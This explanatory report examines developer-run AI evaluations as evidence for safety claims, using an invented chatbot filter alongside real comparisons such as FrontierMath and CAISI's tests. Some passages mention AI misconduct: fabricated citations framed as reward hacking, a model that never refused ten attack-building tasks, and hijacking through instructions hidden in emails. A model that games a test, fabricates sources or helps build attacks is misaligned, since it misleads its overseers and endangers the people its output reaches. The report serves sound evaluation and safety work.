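# Developer-Run AI Evaluations as Evidence for Safety Claims

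## Who tests an AI system and what a safety claim needs

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) describes evaluations of AI systems as "structured procedures that generate evidence about system properties", such as how well a chatbot answers medical questions or whether a determined user can talk it into helping with a crime. The company that builds a system usually evaluates it first, and often uses the results to justify calling it safe. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that the companies training the most capable models largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public learns afterwards. How much the results can show about safety depends partly on who produced them and partly on what the company says they show.

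The running example is an invented case in which a team of six at a software company builds a filter for the company's chatbot. The filter gives every incoming request a score between 0 and 1, and flags the request as harmful when the score reaches a threshold. The team writes 400 test requests, half of them harmful and half harmless, labels them itself, and spends two weeks adjusting the filter and the threshold. On the last day the filter flags 194 of the 200 harmful requests (97%) and only four of the 200 harmless ones. The team wants to announce that the filter is safe to deploy. Everyone on the team is honest, and the filter may well be good, but the announcement is hard to check because it is hard to say what observation would prove it wrong.

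### First, second and third parties

The team's own testing is first-party evaluation, in which the developer tests what it has made. If the company hired a security firm to try to get harmful requests past the filter, the firm would be doing second-party evaluation because it would be the developer's contractor. Third-party evaluation is done by a body independent of the developer, such as a university group that tests the filter on its own initiative and budget. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) places these on a spectrum of independence, and independence also varies within each label. An engineer from another department of the same company is a first-party tester but is outside the creator team, meaning the people who designed, trained or tuned the filter and those who report to them. That engineer has less at stake than the creator team if the filter fails, but is still paid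 by the same employer.

Insiders know the system best, but their results can be biased in their own favour. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, supports outside testing because thousands of people are willing to probe AI systems for risks, and because they bring a range of backgrounds and have no commercial ties. The argument from numbers works well for a public chatbot, but less well for a filter that nobody outside the company can reach yet, because developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026).

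In practice, the line between second-party and third-party testing is not always clear, partly because of how testers are paid. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market rate and refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). When the developer pays, this is second-party work by the definitions above. Yet it would be allowed under AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for independent third-party organisations to work inside AI companies. The letter rules out ownership by the developer, other significant business with it and pay contingent on findings, but does not prohibit ordinary fees.

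The type of work can blur the line between outside and in-house testing as much as the fee does. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop such models, counts several different activities as third-party assessment. An outsider may design new tests, rerun the developer's tests with identical prompts and scoring, or lend the developer specialists during a busy period. Suppose the university group runs the filter team's 400 requests and gets 97% again. An outsider has now produced the number, but the filter team chose every case. Developers can also shape the agenda in other ways. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors to work to, including time to fix findings before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* then named four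 outside organisations, including Apollo Research, that would assess its models and safeguards from within the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) records that OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems. This arrangement fits none of the usual categories, since the two companies are independent in ownership but compete directly.

Government institutes test AI models, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* overstates the case when it says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on vendors that companies select. But the institutes also depend on companies for access before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, all of which can weaken their work. Readers therefore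 need to know more than that a model was "third-party tested". Bommasani and colleagues recommend disclosing how long and how deep the access was, whether the developer paid, and whether it restricted what the evaluator could publish. These facts are necessary for judging an evaluator's independence, but not sufficient.

### Two meanings of calibration

The filter team might describe its two weeks as "calibrating the filter". "Calibrating" has two meanings in AI testing, and a result in one sense is not evidence of calibration in the other.

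In the older, statistical sense, a system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For a filter whose scores are meant as probabilities, this means that among all requests with a score of *p*, a fraction *p* really are harmful:

P(harmful | score = *p*) = *p*

If 40 of the team's requests score 0.9 and 36 of them are harmful, the filter is well calibrated at that score. If only 24 are harmful, it is overconfident. A filter can be well calibrated without being useful. Half the requests in the team's test set are harmful, so a filter that gave every request a score of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

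Calibration also depends on the mix of requests, so a filter that is well calibrated on a test set can be badly overconfident in live traffic. Suppose half the requests in a test set are harmful, and 36 of the 40 requests that score 0.9 are harmful. A harmful request is then nine times as likely as a harmless one to get that score. Suppose also that only one in 1,000 live requests is harmful, and that each kind of request otherwise resembles the team's examples. There are then 999 harmless requests for every harmful one, so the chance that a request scoring 0.9 is harmful falls from 90% to 9 in 1,008, or under 1%.

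The other meaning concerns the instrument that does the marking. Suppose the team wants to try the filter on 20,000 requests from the chatbot's logs, too many for people to label. It could use a model judge, an AI model that scores the outputs of the system under test, to decide whether the filter treated each request correctly. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that a language model often does the scoring in automated evaluations. Someone then has to check the judge. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the first year of testing at the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the usual method. Experts in the subject write a marking guide, a model uses it to mark answers, and the institute calibrates the model's marks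 using scores from human experts.

Calibrating a judge in this way improves the measurement but does not change the filter. The judge is also only as good as the labels used to calibrate it. If the filter team supplies those labels, a well-calibrated judge will apply the team's idea of what counts as harmful, along with any oversights in it, to all 20,000 requests.

The team spent its two weeks on a calibration sprint, a short exercise in which the creator team adjusts a system, its thresholds or its scoring method against known cases. This fits neither meaning exactly. A sprint produces a better-adjusted filter and a measure of how well that filter fits cases the team already knew. Its counterpart is a legibility evaluation, which tests whether people who did not build the system can follow, check and reproduce the evidence about it from the record alone. For example, the company might give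 an outsider the folder of requests, labels, settings and results, and see whether they can arrive at 194 out of 200 without asking the team any questions.

Neither term is standard or has an agreed source. In official guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?* from ISED, Canada's industry department, comes closest to the second. It says evaluation reports should let readers assess an evaluation's quality and limits, and let other evaluators replicate it where feasible. A legibility evaluation checks with actual readers whether a report does this. It tests only the report, which may clearly describe a poor filter.

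### What a safety claim must name

A safety claim is a statement that a named system keeps a named harm below a stated level in named conditions. Anyone relying on the claim also needs to know how much uncertainty remains. "The filter is safe" loosely identifies the system but omits the conditions, the harm, its level and the remaining uncertainty.

Identifying the system takes some care. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a reported flaw they need to know the model, its version and how the user accessed it, since a product such as Anthropic's Claude comes in many versions and modes and also runs inside other companies' software. For the filter, the version includes the threshold. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 lets more requests through, so the two settings have different safety records even if the code is identical. Updates cause the same problem on a larger scale. *Frontier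 AI Auditing* finds that companies frequently update systems without giving third parties access to reassess them, so the existing findings describe an earlier version of the product.

Kalkar and colleagues give the fullest list of conditions. In their view, a finding should specify the permitted and excluded uses, the operating environment, the users and the people affected, who has authority over the final decision, which outside tools and data influence the outcome, which controls were in place, and what the evaluators left out. A finding should not automatically be applied to another setting or group of users. Their example is a model that one customer uses to draft emails and another uses to screen job applicants. Only the second use may warrant independent verification, even though the model is the same.

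The filter team needs a narrower category than "harmful requests", because an average over many harms can hide a failure on the worst of them. Suppose that 20 of the 200 harmful test requests asked for help with weapons, and that five of the filter's six misses were among those 20. The filter would still catch 97% of harmful requests overall, but it would let through a quarter of the weapons requests. The AI Security Institute had a similar problem when it tested hacking skills, because performance varied so much between areas of cybersecurity that a low score in one could not be taken to represent the others.

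The level and the uncertainty belong together. No finite test can show that a filter never misses, so the team has to say what rate of misses it considers acceptable and how sure it is that the true rate is lower. A version of the announcement that somebody could check might read:

> Version 1.3 of the filter, with its threshold at 0.7, screens requests to the company's English-language text chatbot for adult customers. There it misses fewer than 5 in 100 plainly worded requests for instructions on making weapons, as the company's written policy defines them. The team is 95% confident of this. The claim does not cover disguised wording, other languages or attached files, which the team has not tested.

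An outsider could now collect fresh requests of the stated kind, run them through version 1.3 and count the misses. The team's existing numbers would not support the claim. Even if all 200 harmful requests had concerned weapons, and the team had seen none of them before the test, six misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of almost 6% at that level of confidence. People who want weapons instructions also have a strong reason to disguise their requests, so the claim could be true and still be a poor basis for deployment. This weakness is easier to see with the new wording than with "safe". A filter that flagged every request would also satisfy the claim, so the team would want a separate statement about false alarms.

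A safety case is a structured argument that links a safety claim to the evidence and assumptions it rests on. For the filter, the evidence might be a test on fresh requests. The argument would then have to state that those requests resemble what customers will send, that the labels are right, and that nobody will change the threshold after release without a new test. Stating these assumptions lets critics challenge each one. The Frontier Model Forum describes reviewers who trace such arguments link by link, and lists faults they commonly find, including treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety and being overconfident that attackers will not find simple ways around a safeguard. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building outside evaluation around the same idea, with evaluators trying to verify or falsify specific claims that developers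 make. The Forum acknowledges that the documents in a safety case describe the system as its designers intended it, and that the system in operation may differ.

### Integrity and validity

Evidence can fail to support a safety claim in two separate ways. It can lack integrity, meaning that the team did not gather or report it accurately, or it can lack validity, meaning that the test does not measure what the claim is about. Either problem can occur even when the team is honest.

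Suppose the filter team had started with 211 harmful requests and, on the ninth day, removed eleven because their labels seemed debatable. The final filter misses eight of those eleven. With all eleven back in the test, it catches 197 of 211, or about 93%, compared with the 97% the team reports. Nobody lied and each decision was reasonable by itself, but the evidence lost its integrity because the team made those decisions while looking at the scores and kept no record of them.

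A test can lack validity even when its records are perfect. The six engineers wrote all the harmful requests in complete sentences and stated the purpose of each one openly. Real customers misspell words, and some spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. The 97% may therefore be accurate only for harmful requests written by engineers. The Frontier Model Forum gives more serious examples of this problem: a test of knowledge about pathogens may reflect general microbiology more than the ability to make a biological weapon, and a hacking exercise may test skill at puzzles more than skill at attacking real systems. Evaluators often have little choice but to use such substitutes because, as the AI Security Institute points out, testing directly for the ability to cause large-scale harm would itself be dangerous. They then need separate evidence that results on the substitute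 test track the ability they are concerned about.

The two faults call for different checks. An outsider who reruns the team's 200 harmful requests can catch a mistake in the code or the count, and one who also has the complete original files can find the eleven missing requests. Rerunning the test will not show that the requests sound as if engineers wrote them, because the same sentences go through the same filter and produce the same 97%. To find that out, someone has to read the requests and compare them with what customers write. But that reader may approve an excellent test design without noticing that the team's script skipped every tenth request.

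## How far results lean when the creators do the testing

The filter team chose the requests, labelled them, adjusted the filter and reported the result. An honest team can bias the result at each of these steps, usually without noticing. Researchers in several fields have compared creators' results with outsiders', and the gaps ranged from almost nothing to more than half of the announced score.

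### How honest testers get flattering results

Bias can enter with the choice of test. A team writes test cases for dangers it has already thought of, and it has usually built something to deal with them. The six engineers would naturally test the kinds of request they designed the filter to catch. Developers of large models also choose which benchmarks (shared sets of tasks for comparing systems) to run. Some benchmark questions end up in a model's training data, so a high score partly reflects memory. *Large Language Models* (2026) describes models from DeepSeek and OpenAI whose scores on programming problems fell sharply when the problems were newer than the models' training data or release. This suggests that some of the older problems were in the training data.

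A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the effort made to bring out the most a system can do in a test. This includes the instructions the model gets, the tools it can use and the number of attempts. Developers know which settings suit their own model and have less reason to look for those that suit a rival's. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only eight of the reports reran the rival models under one set-up, while 22 copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. When a report mixes copied and new scores, part of the gap between two models may come from differences in how they were tested.

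Someone then has to decide which answers are right, and scorers who can see what the system did can settle close calls in its favour. If the filter lets through a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, an engineer who sees this may decide that the customer was asking about safety and label the request harmless. The same engineer might have labelled it harmful if the filter had blocked it. Labelling every request before running the filter prevents this.

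A model judge has no stake in the launch, but it can have its own biases. *Large Language Models* notes that judges can favour longer answers, or whichever answer they see first. A judge that shares a developer or much of its training with the system being tested might also favour that system's style. *OPOR-Bench* (2025) measured this by having two models mark their own and each other's reports on public opinion. On average, DeepSeek-V3 marked its own reports up by 0.03 points and GPT-4o marked its own down by 0.02. The difference in strictness between the two judges was more than ten times as large, with DeepSeek-V3 giving an average of 4.02 and GPT-4o 3.62 on identical reports.

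That result comes from two models and one writing task, and it does not address a further problem with safety tests. If the filter and its judge were built from the same base model, both may miss a harmful request written in slang. The judge will then mark the filter's error as a correct decision, even if it is not biased towards the filter.

People who work together share blind spots. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of the faults in a filter for abusive messages will both miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but the full 20% if they have the same training and overlook the same faults. Adding another engineer from the same team may therefore help much less than adding someone who has spent years reading abusive messages.

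When the team writes its announcement, it can choose among many true numbers. If most of the misses were weapons requests, for example, it could report the overall 97% and leave that category out. Developers can also choose which version of a system to report on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick optimised for conversational style on LM Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. This version differed substantially from the one released to the public. A developer that tries several versions in private and enters only the best also benefits from luck, since the top score among ten equally good versions will usually be above their average.

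A launch date can make this bias worse. The team looks for mistakes in the test when a result disappoints but stops looking when a good result arrives on the last day, so it leaves in mistakes that raised the score. This argument rests on incentives, not on a measured effect. Similar pressure can affect outside assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses their non-public information.

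### Why the direction depends on the claim

Generous testing raises a score, which supports a claim that a system performs well. But many safety claims state that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and a low score supports those claims.

Suppose the company also wants to claim that its chatbot cannot write working malware, and tests it on 50 tasks. With one attempt at each task and no means of running code, the chatbot solves three (6%). With ten attempts and a computer to run code on, it solves 20 (40%). A sales team promoting the chatbot as a programming assistant would prefer the second set-up, while a safety team that used only the default settings would report 6%. Both results would be accurate, but criminals can also run code and make ten attempts, so the safety claim has to be judged against the 40% result.

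In its example elicitation guidelines, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, distinguishes real limits on a model's ability from "spurious" failures that a small fix would remove. A spurious failure might occur because a bug cut off the model's instructions, the model refused on ethical grounds, or it submitted an unchecked answer with plenty of computing budget left. Under the guidelines, evaluators improve the model's performance on practice tasks and then run the final test. If spurious failures appear there too, the evaluators fix them and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. If excluding or repeating runs significantly lowers the total score, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. At the end, the evaluators declare that they do not think another team could do much better, and ideally another team then tries.

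METR describes these recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not carried out a full evaluation by this method when it wrote them. The underlying logic is still sound, because a test shows only the least a model can do, and a model that was weakly elicited may be able to do more.

The filter team has to show both that the filter catches plainly worded requests and that people cannot get around it. The first claim requires a fair sample of such requests, and the second requires skilled attackers with time to try. If the team spends two weeks improving the filter and one afternoon attacking it, the filter will look harder to get around than it is, however carefully the team counts the results.

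### Creators and outsiders in other fields

Courts and psychiatric hospitals use risk assessment tools to judge how likely a prisoner or patient is to offend. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, pooled 83 studies of nine such tools, covering 30,165 people. They compared studies that had one of the tool's designers among the authors with studies that did not. Their measure of accuracy was the diagnostic odds ratio:

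(odds that the tool flags a person who goes on to offend) ÷ (odds that it flags a person who does not)

The designers' studies averaged 6.22 and the independent studies 3.08, on a scale where a useless tool scores 1. If a tool flags half of the people who do not offend, a score of 6.22 means it also flags 86% of future offenders, while a score of 3.08 means it flags 75%. The review had excluded studies that calibrated a tool, on the grounds that they probably gave inflated results, so the gap does not come from designers testing a tool on the same cases they used to tune it.

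The estimate is fragile, though. Designers contributed only 12 of the 104 groups of people in the data. The main analysis combined people rated as moderate risk with those rated as high risk. When Singh and colleagues counted the moderate-risk people as low risk instead, they found no clear effect. They also adjusted for the type of offence and for the ethnic mix and average age of each group, and the *p*-value rose from 0.02 to 0.08. The estimated effect grew slightly in that adjustment, but the uncertainty around it grew more.

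Singh and colleagues offer several explanations. Designers may leave studies unpublished when their tool does poorly, which would be bias in the ordinary sense. They may also train the tool's users more carefully, or test it on people like those they built it for. In the last two cases, the tool really does work better in the designers' studies, but a hospital that uses it less carefully or on different patients will still get the lower accuracy.

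Earlier reviews of the same question had disagreed. One found an authorship effect and two did not. Designers of two of the tools wrote one of those two, and tool designers supervised the other, a master's thesis. Singh and colleagues criticise the statistics in both, so the reviewers' interest may not explain their findings, but the pattern shows how hard it can be to find a disinterested reviewer in a small field. None of the 25 studies with a tool's designer or translator among the authors disclosed that interest.

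Medicine has far more data. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The review had only four papers on harms. They gave a ratio of 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93), so sponsorship could make reassuring results on harms much more common or somewhat less common. TranspariMED (2017), a campaign for openness about clinical trials, wrote that the review had found fewer harms in company studies, which overstates the evidence from those four papers. The best-measured effect of sponsorship in medicine is therefore on whether products are found to work,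 and applying it to safety results is a guess.

The review also casts doubt on better blinding as a remedy. Sponsored studies were more likely than others to have satisfactory blinding and still had more favourable results, so unblinded scoring cannot explain the gap. The reviewers also found no difference in selective reporting of outcomes, and concluded that the standard checklist for bias does not capture the cause. Companies may choose research questions that are likely to favour their product, or pay for trials of products they already expect to succeed. The second practice would raise the success rate without distorting any individual trial.

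More recent figures show the same pattern but cover a narrower comparison. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Trials with striking successes probably attract more citations, so both percentages are likely to be higher than for trials in general.

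A product that predicts illness is more like the filter than a drug is. Epic Systems sells hospitals record-keeping software that includes a model to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. This figure is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without sepsis, so random guessing would give 0.5. University of Michigan researchers tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and got 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

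Much of the disagreement came from definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the official one and excluded warnings that came after a clinician had acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said Epic was not wrong in its analysis. But a warning is most useful before anyone has noticed the illness, and Epic's test credited the model for agreeing with clinicians who already had. Epic's evidence could therefore have integrity but lack validity for the hospitals' purpose.

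Results also depend on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that scores in outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. A reader would have thought Epic's figure was fair or the model was useless, depending on whether they saw only the best score or only the worst.

Outsiders later confirmed Epic's figures for its second version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. They measured accuracy scores of 0.82 to 0.92, while Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86. Each health system had first adjusted the model to its own past patients, so the result may not hold for hospitals that skip this step. Despite these scores, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model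 flagged had sepsis when the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

### Developers' scores and outsiders' scores in AI

Developers' figures on a standard public test can be close to what outsiders measure. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of AI models, compared its results with reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The comparison covered one model from each of eight developers, all released between 2023 and 2025. The reported scores ranged from 2.7 points below Epoch's to 2.8 points above, and none of the differences was statistically significant. One of the eight scores came from another evaluator with the developer's endorsement. The seven that developers reported themselves averaged 1.1 points above Epoch's, a difference that chance could easily produce. However, Epoch's scores had standard errors of two to three points,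 so the comparison could not have detected an exaggeration of less than about four points for any single model.

An earlier gap on the same questions was larger. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs. Epoch believed that evaluation settings caused the difference, but could not identify which ones because people who run benchmarks often do not publish their settings. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* likewise reports that many small differences in setup can together produce results far from developers' numbers.

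A developer's test set-up can differ from an outsider's without being biased. If an outsider reruns the test with the developer's exact settings and gets the same score, the developer has reported its result accurately. Whether the result is biased then depends on why the developer chose those settings. It is reasonable to choose settings that match what customers will use, but trying many settings and keeping the most flattering without saying so biases the result.

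The best-known case involves FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch created. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of them. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reports that Epoch published its own results on 18 April 2025. The released model solved about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, pointed out that OpenAI's announcement had given two scores for o3, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%, so OpenAI had not hidden the lower figure entirely.

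Several differences could explain the gap. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used more computing time or better supporting software, and notes that the two organisations used different problem sets, with 180 problems in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch's. The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. The 25% may therefore have been accurate for a system that customers could not use. Stronger models have long since overtaken o3, and Epoch AI's *AI in math* showed GPT-6 Astra leading on mathematics benchmarks in September 2026, but announcements can still conflate a laboratory version with a product.

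OpenAI's relationship with the test added to the suspicion. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and could see the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about it. This access would have allowed OpenAI to prepare its model for the test, but it is not evidence that OpenAI did so. The differences in model and computing power could explain the gap on their own.

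More recent comparisons show how much depends on which tests a developer selects. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026. On the tests in DeepSeek's own report, the model was roughly level with American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it was closer to one released eight months earlier. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, where V4 Pro got 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got 91%, so the gap did not arise simply because the two measured the same thing differently. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test that asks models to rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro got 44% and Opus 4.6 got 60%.

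CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which prevented it from picking the ones that DeepSeek did badly on. But an evaluator that is independent of the developer can still have an interest in the outcome, and CAISI may have had one. When it evaluated earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, the announcement from NIST, its parent agency, quoted the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates".

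In July 2026 CAISI published a similar comparison for another Chinese company's model. Z.ai had said that its GLM-5.2 fell between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Here too CAISI could reproduce the developer's figures on public tests. It used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests because scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. An outsider who did not know about the prompt would have got lower scores than Z.ai and might have accused it of exaggerating.

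For a safety claim, the results that Z.ai left out matter more than the ones it reported. It published nothing on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, its safeguards, or its resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads, such as an email. CAISI found that the model never refused in ten tasks that involved building attacks on software, and that none of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks CAISI tried succeeded. The missing results were therefore both good and bad for Z.ai. When a developer leaves out a result, readers have no figure to correct for bias, but they also cannot conclude from the gap that the system failed.

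Outside evaluation is uncommon even for models that anyone can download. *The novelty exposed* covered such models, and only eight of the 40 reports included any third-party result. A broader set of comparisons might look worse for developers than Epoch's eight models did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites 2024 research in which third parties often got substantially lower scores than developers had reported, and developers frequently used non-standard prompts.

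### What insiders can find

Creators have advantages as testers because they know how the system works, what it was trained on and where it failed during development. A team that built a message filter might know, for instance, that it reads long messages in blocks of 500 words and can miss a request split across two blocks. An outsider could test for weeks without finding this flaw.

When Epic tested its second sepsis model, it found that the scores were unreliable during a patient's first hour in hospital if no blood count was available. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues excluded those scores, along with the patients who developed sepsis in that period. This removed between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The advice helped the researchers interpret the model correctly and made a serious limit known to hospitals, but it also meant that the accuracy figure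 left out patients the model could not reliably assess. Hospitals need both that figure and the number of patients it leaves out.

Developers often have better testing tools than outsiders, too. METR supplies basic software for running models as agents but expects developers to have significantly better versions. CAISI tested copies of American models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get, to measure what the models could do at their best. Outsiders without such tools or access may underestimate a model. In November 2025, Epoch gave models ten times as much computing budget on FrontierMath after noticing that they were increasingly using up their allowance.

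Independent evaluators also make mistakes. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a fault in its automatic marking of one problem and gave five versions of OpenAI's models credit for answers they had got right. A much larger correction followed in June, when Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of the collection's problems. Marking right answers as wrong is unfair to the developer in a mathematics test, but in a test of whether a model can help to build a weapon, it would make the model look safer than it is. People might then not check the result because an independent evaluator had produced it.

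### Why no single discount will do

Subtracting a standard amount for bias from a developer's score does not work, because the available estimates lead to very different corrections. The average gap in Epoch's comparison of science scores would reduce the filter's 97% catch rate to 96%. Singh and colleagues' results suggest roughly halving the diagnostic odds ratio, which would reduce the catch rate to about 94% if false alarms stayed the same. A proportional drop as large as the one in the o3 case, from 25% to 10%, would reduce it to 39%. Cochrane's figure of 1.27 cannot be applied because it describes how often studies reach a favourable result, not how far they inflate a score.

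These numbers come from different products, measures and kinds of outsider, and most of them describe how well something performs. To estimate how much to discount developers' AI safety results, researchers would need many safety claims that both a developer and an outsider had tested, with enough detail to separate bias from differences in version and set-up. They would need a separate estimate for claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because those scores have to be corrected upwards. If the company reports that its chatbot solved 6% of the malware tasks, subtracting a few points for bias would make the safety claim look stronger, even though the reader has reason to trust it less.

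## Running a calibration sprint and freezing what it produced

Readers cannot correct the filter team's 97% by subtracting a standard amount. To get a better number, the team has to test the filter on requests that played no part in adjusting it, and decide how the test will work before seeing any results. The team already used the original 400 requests to adjust the filter, so suppose it runs the sprint again with new ones.

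### Writing the question and dividing the cases

The team begins by writing down the question the final test will answer, because this determines the pass mark and the number of cases. The claim drafted earlier was that the filter misses fewer than 5 in 100 plainly worded requests for weapons instructions, with 95% confidence. A test on 100 such requests would support that claim only if the filter missed no more than one. The team doubts that the filter is that good yet, so it settles for a weaker claim of fewer than 15 misses in 100, which would be enough for a trial among the company's own staff. The filter can then miss up to eight of the 100 requests, so the pass mark is 92. The team also decides that the filter may flag at most five of 100 harmless requests.

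An engineer from another department then collects 200 requests for weapons instructions and 200 harmless requests, and divides them at random into three sets:

| Set | Harmful | Harmless | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 40 | 40 | Adjusting the filter and its threshold, as often as the team likes |
| Validation | 60 | 60 | Choosing between the adjusted versions |
| Sealed | 100 | 100 | One test of the chosen version |

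The creator team can read the development requests, but it sees only scores for the validation set and nothing of the sealed set until the test is over. If the engineer wrote several wordings of one request, they all go into the same set so that the team can't tune the filter on near-copies of the sealed requests. Random division makes the three sets similar to one another, but all three may still differ from what customers write.

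### Labelling blind and checking the scorer

Two people from outside the team label every request before the filter runs, without seeing each other's labels, and a third settles disagreements. They record how often the first two disagreed, because this shows how much of a scorer's apparent error could come from the labels. If the first two agree on only 85% of requests, a scorer that agrees with one of them 85% of the time may label as well as a person.

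The team then checks the scorer, which may be a script, a person or a model judge, on cases with known answers, some of which should be very simple. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) describes a test of AI systems that review computer code. An earlier round of hand scoring had counted claims in four runs that had produced no answer, so Kwon rebuilt the scoring method and measured everything again.

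The check needs plenty of known-bad cases, because overall agreement can be high even if the scorer approves everything. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used an automatic checker and a model judge to decide whether citations were real. Its plan required at least 90% agreement with hand-checked labels, and the two together reached 96%. This result could not rule out a judge that called every citation real, so the researchers ran a second check on 150 citations with extra fabricated ones. The judge was right in 43 of the 45 cases where it had overruled the checker and accepted a citation, and in 48 of the 60 where it had called a citation fabricated. Accuracy was lowest for citations that the checker had approved and the judge had never examined, with only 12 of 20 verdicts correct. The researchers then had the judge check that group.

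*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem with AI models that screen test questions for faults. About 5.5% of the sentence pairs in BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, were flawed, so a validator that approved every pair would agree with human judges about 94.5% of the time. The AI validators agreed with the judges 94% to 95% of the time but found only 9% to 20% of the flawed pairs. A single human judge found 47% of the flawed pairs, despite agreeing with the other judges only 87% of the time.

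A model judge therefore needs two accuracy figures. Let *q*₁ be the chance that it approves a correct decision by the filter, and *q*₀ the chance that it rejects a wrong one. If the filter is right in a fraction *θ* of cases, the judge will on average report a score of

*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge with *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.7. If the filter is right half the time, this judge reports 60%, and if the filter is right 95% of the time, it reports 87%. The judge makes a poor filter look better and a good one look worse. Anyone who knows both figures can recover the true rate:

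*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of *q*₁ and *q*₀. If the team measures *q*₀ on 20 obviously wrong decisions, it will not know how the judge handles subtle ones.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) recommends testing judges with two kinds of edit, those that should change the verdict and those that should not. For the first kind, the filter team could turn a request for weapons instructions into a question about a museum's weapons collection while keeping most of the words. For the second, it could correct the spelling in a harmful request. Kwon's test used the first kind, mixing 12 true statements about code with 12 that Kwon had altered slightly to make them false. The scorer rejected all 12 false statements, accepted 11 of the true ones and gave no verdict on the other. Kwon had discarded an earlier version because its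 item labels gave away which statements were false. The result is encouraging but weak, because Kwon wrote the alterations and a scorer that misses up to about a quarter of such statements could plausibly catch all 12.

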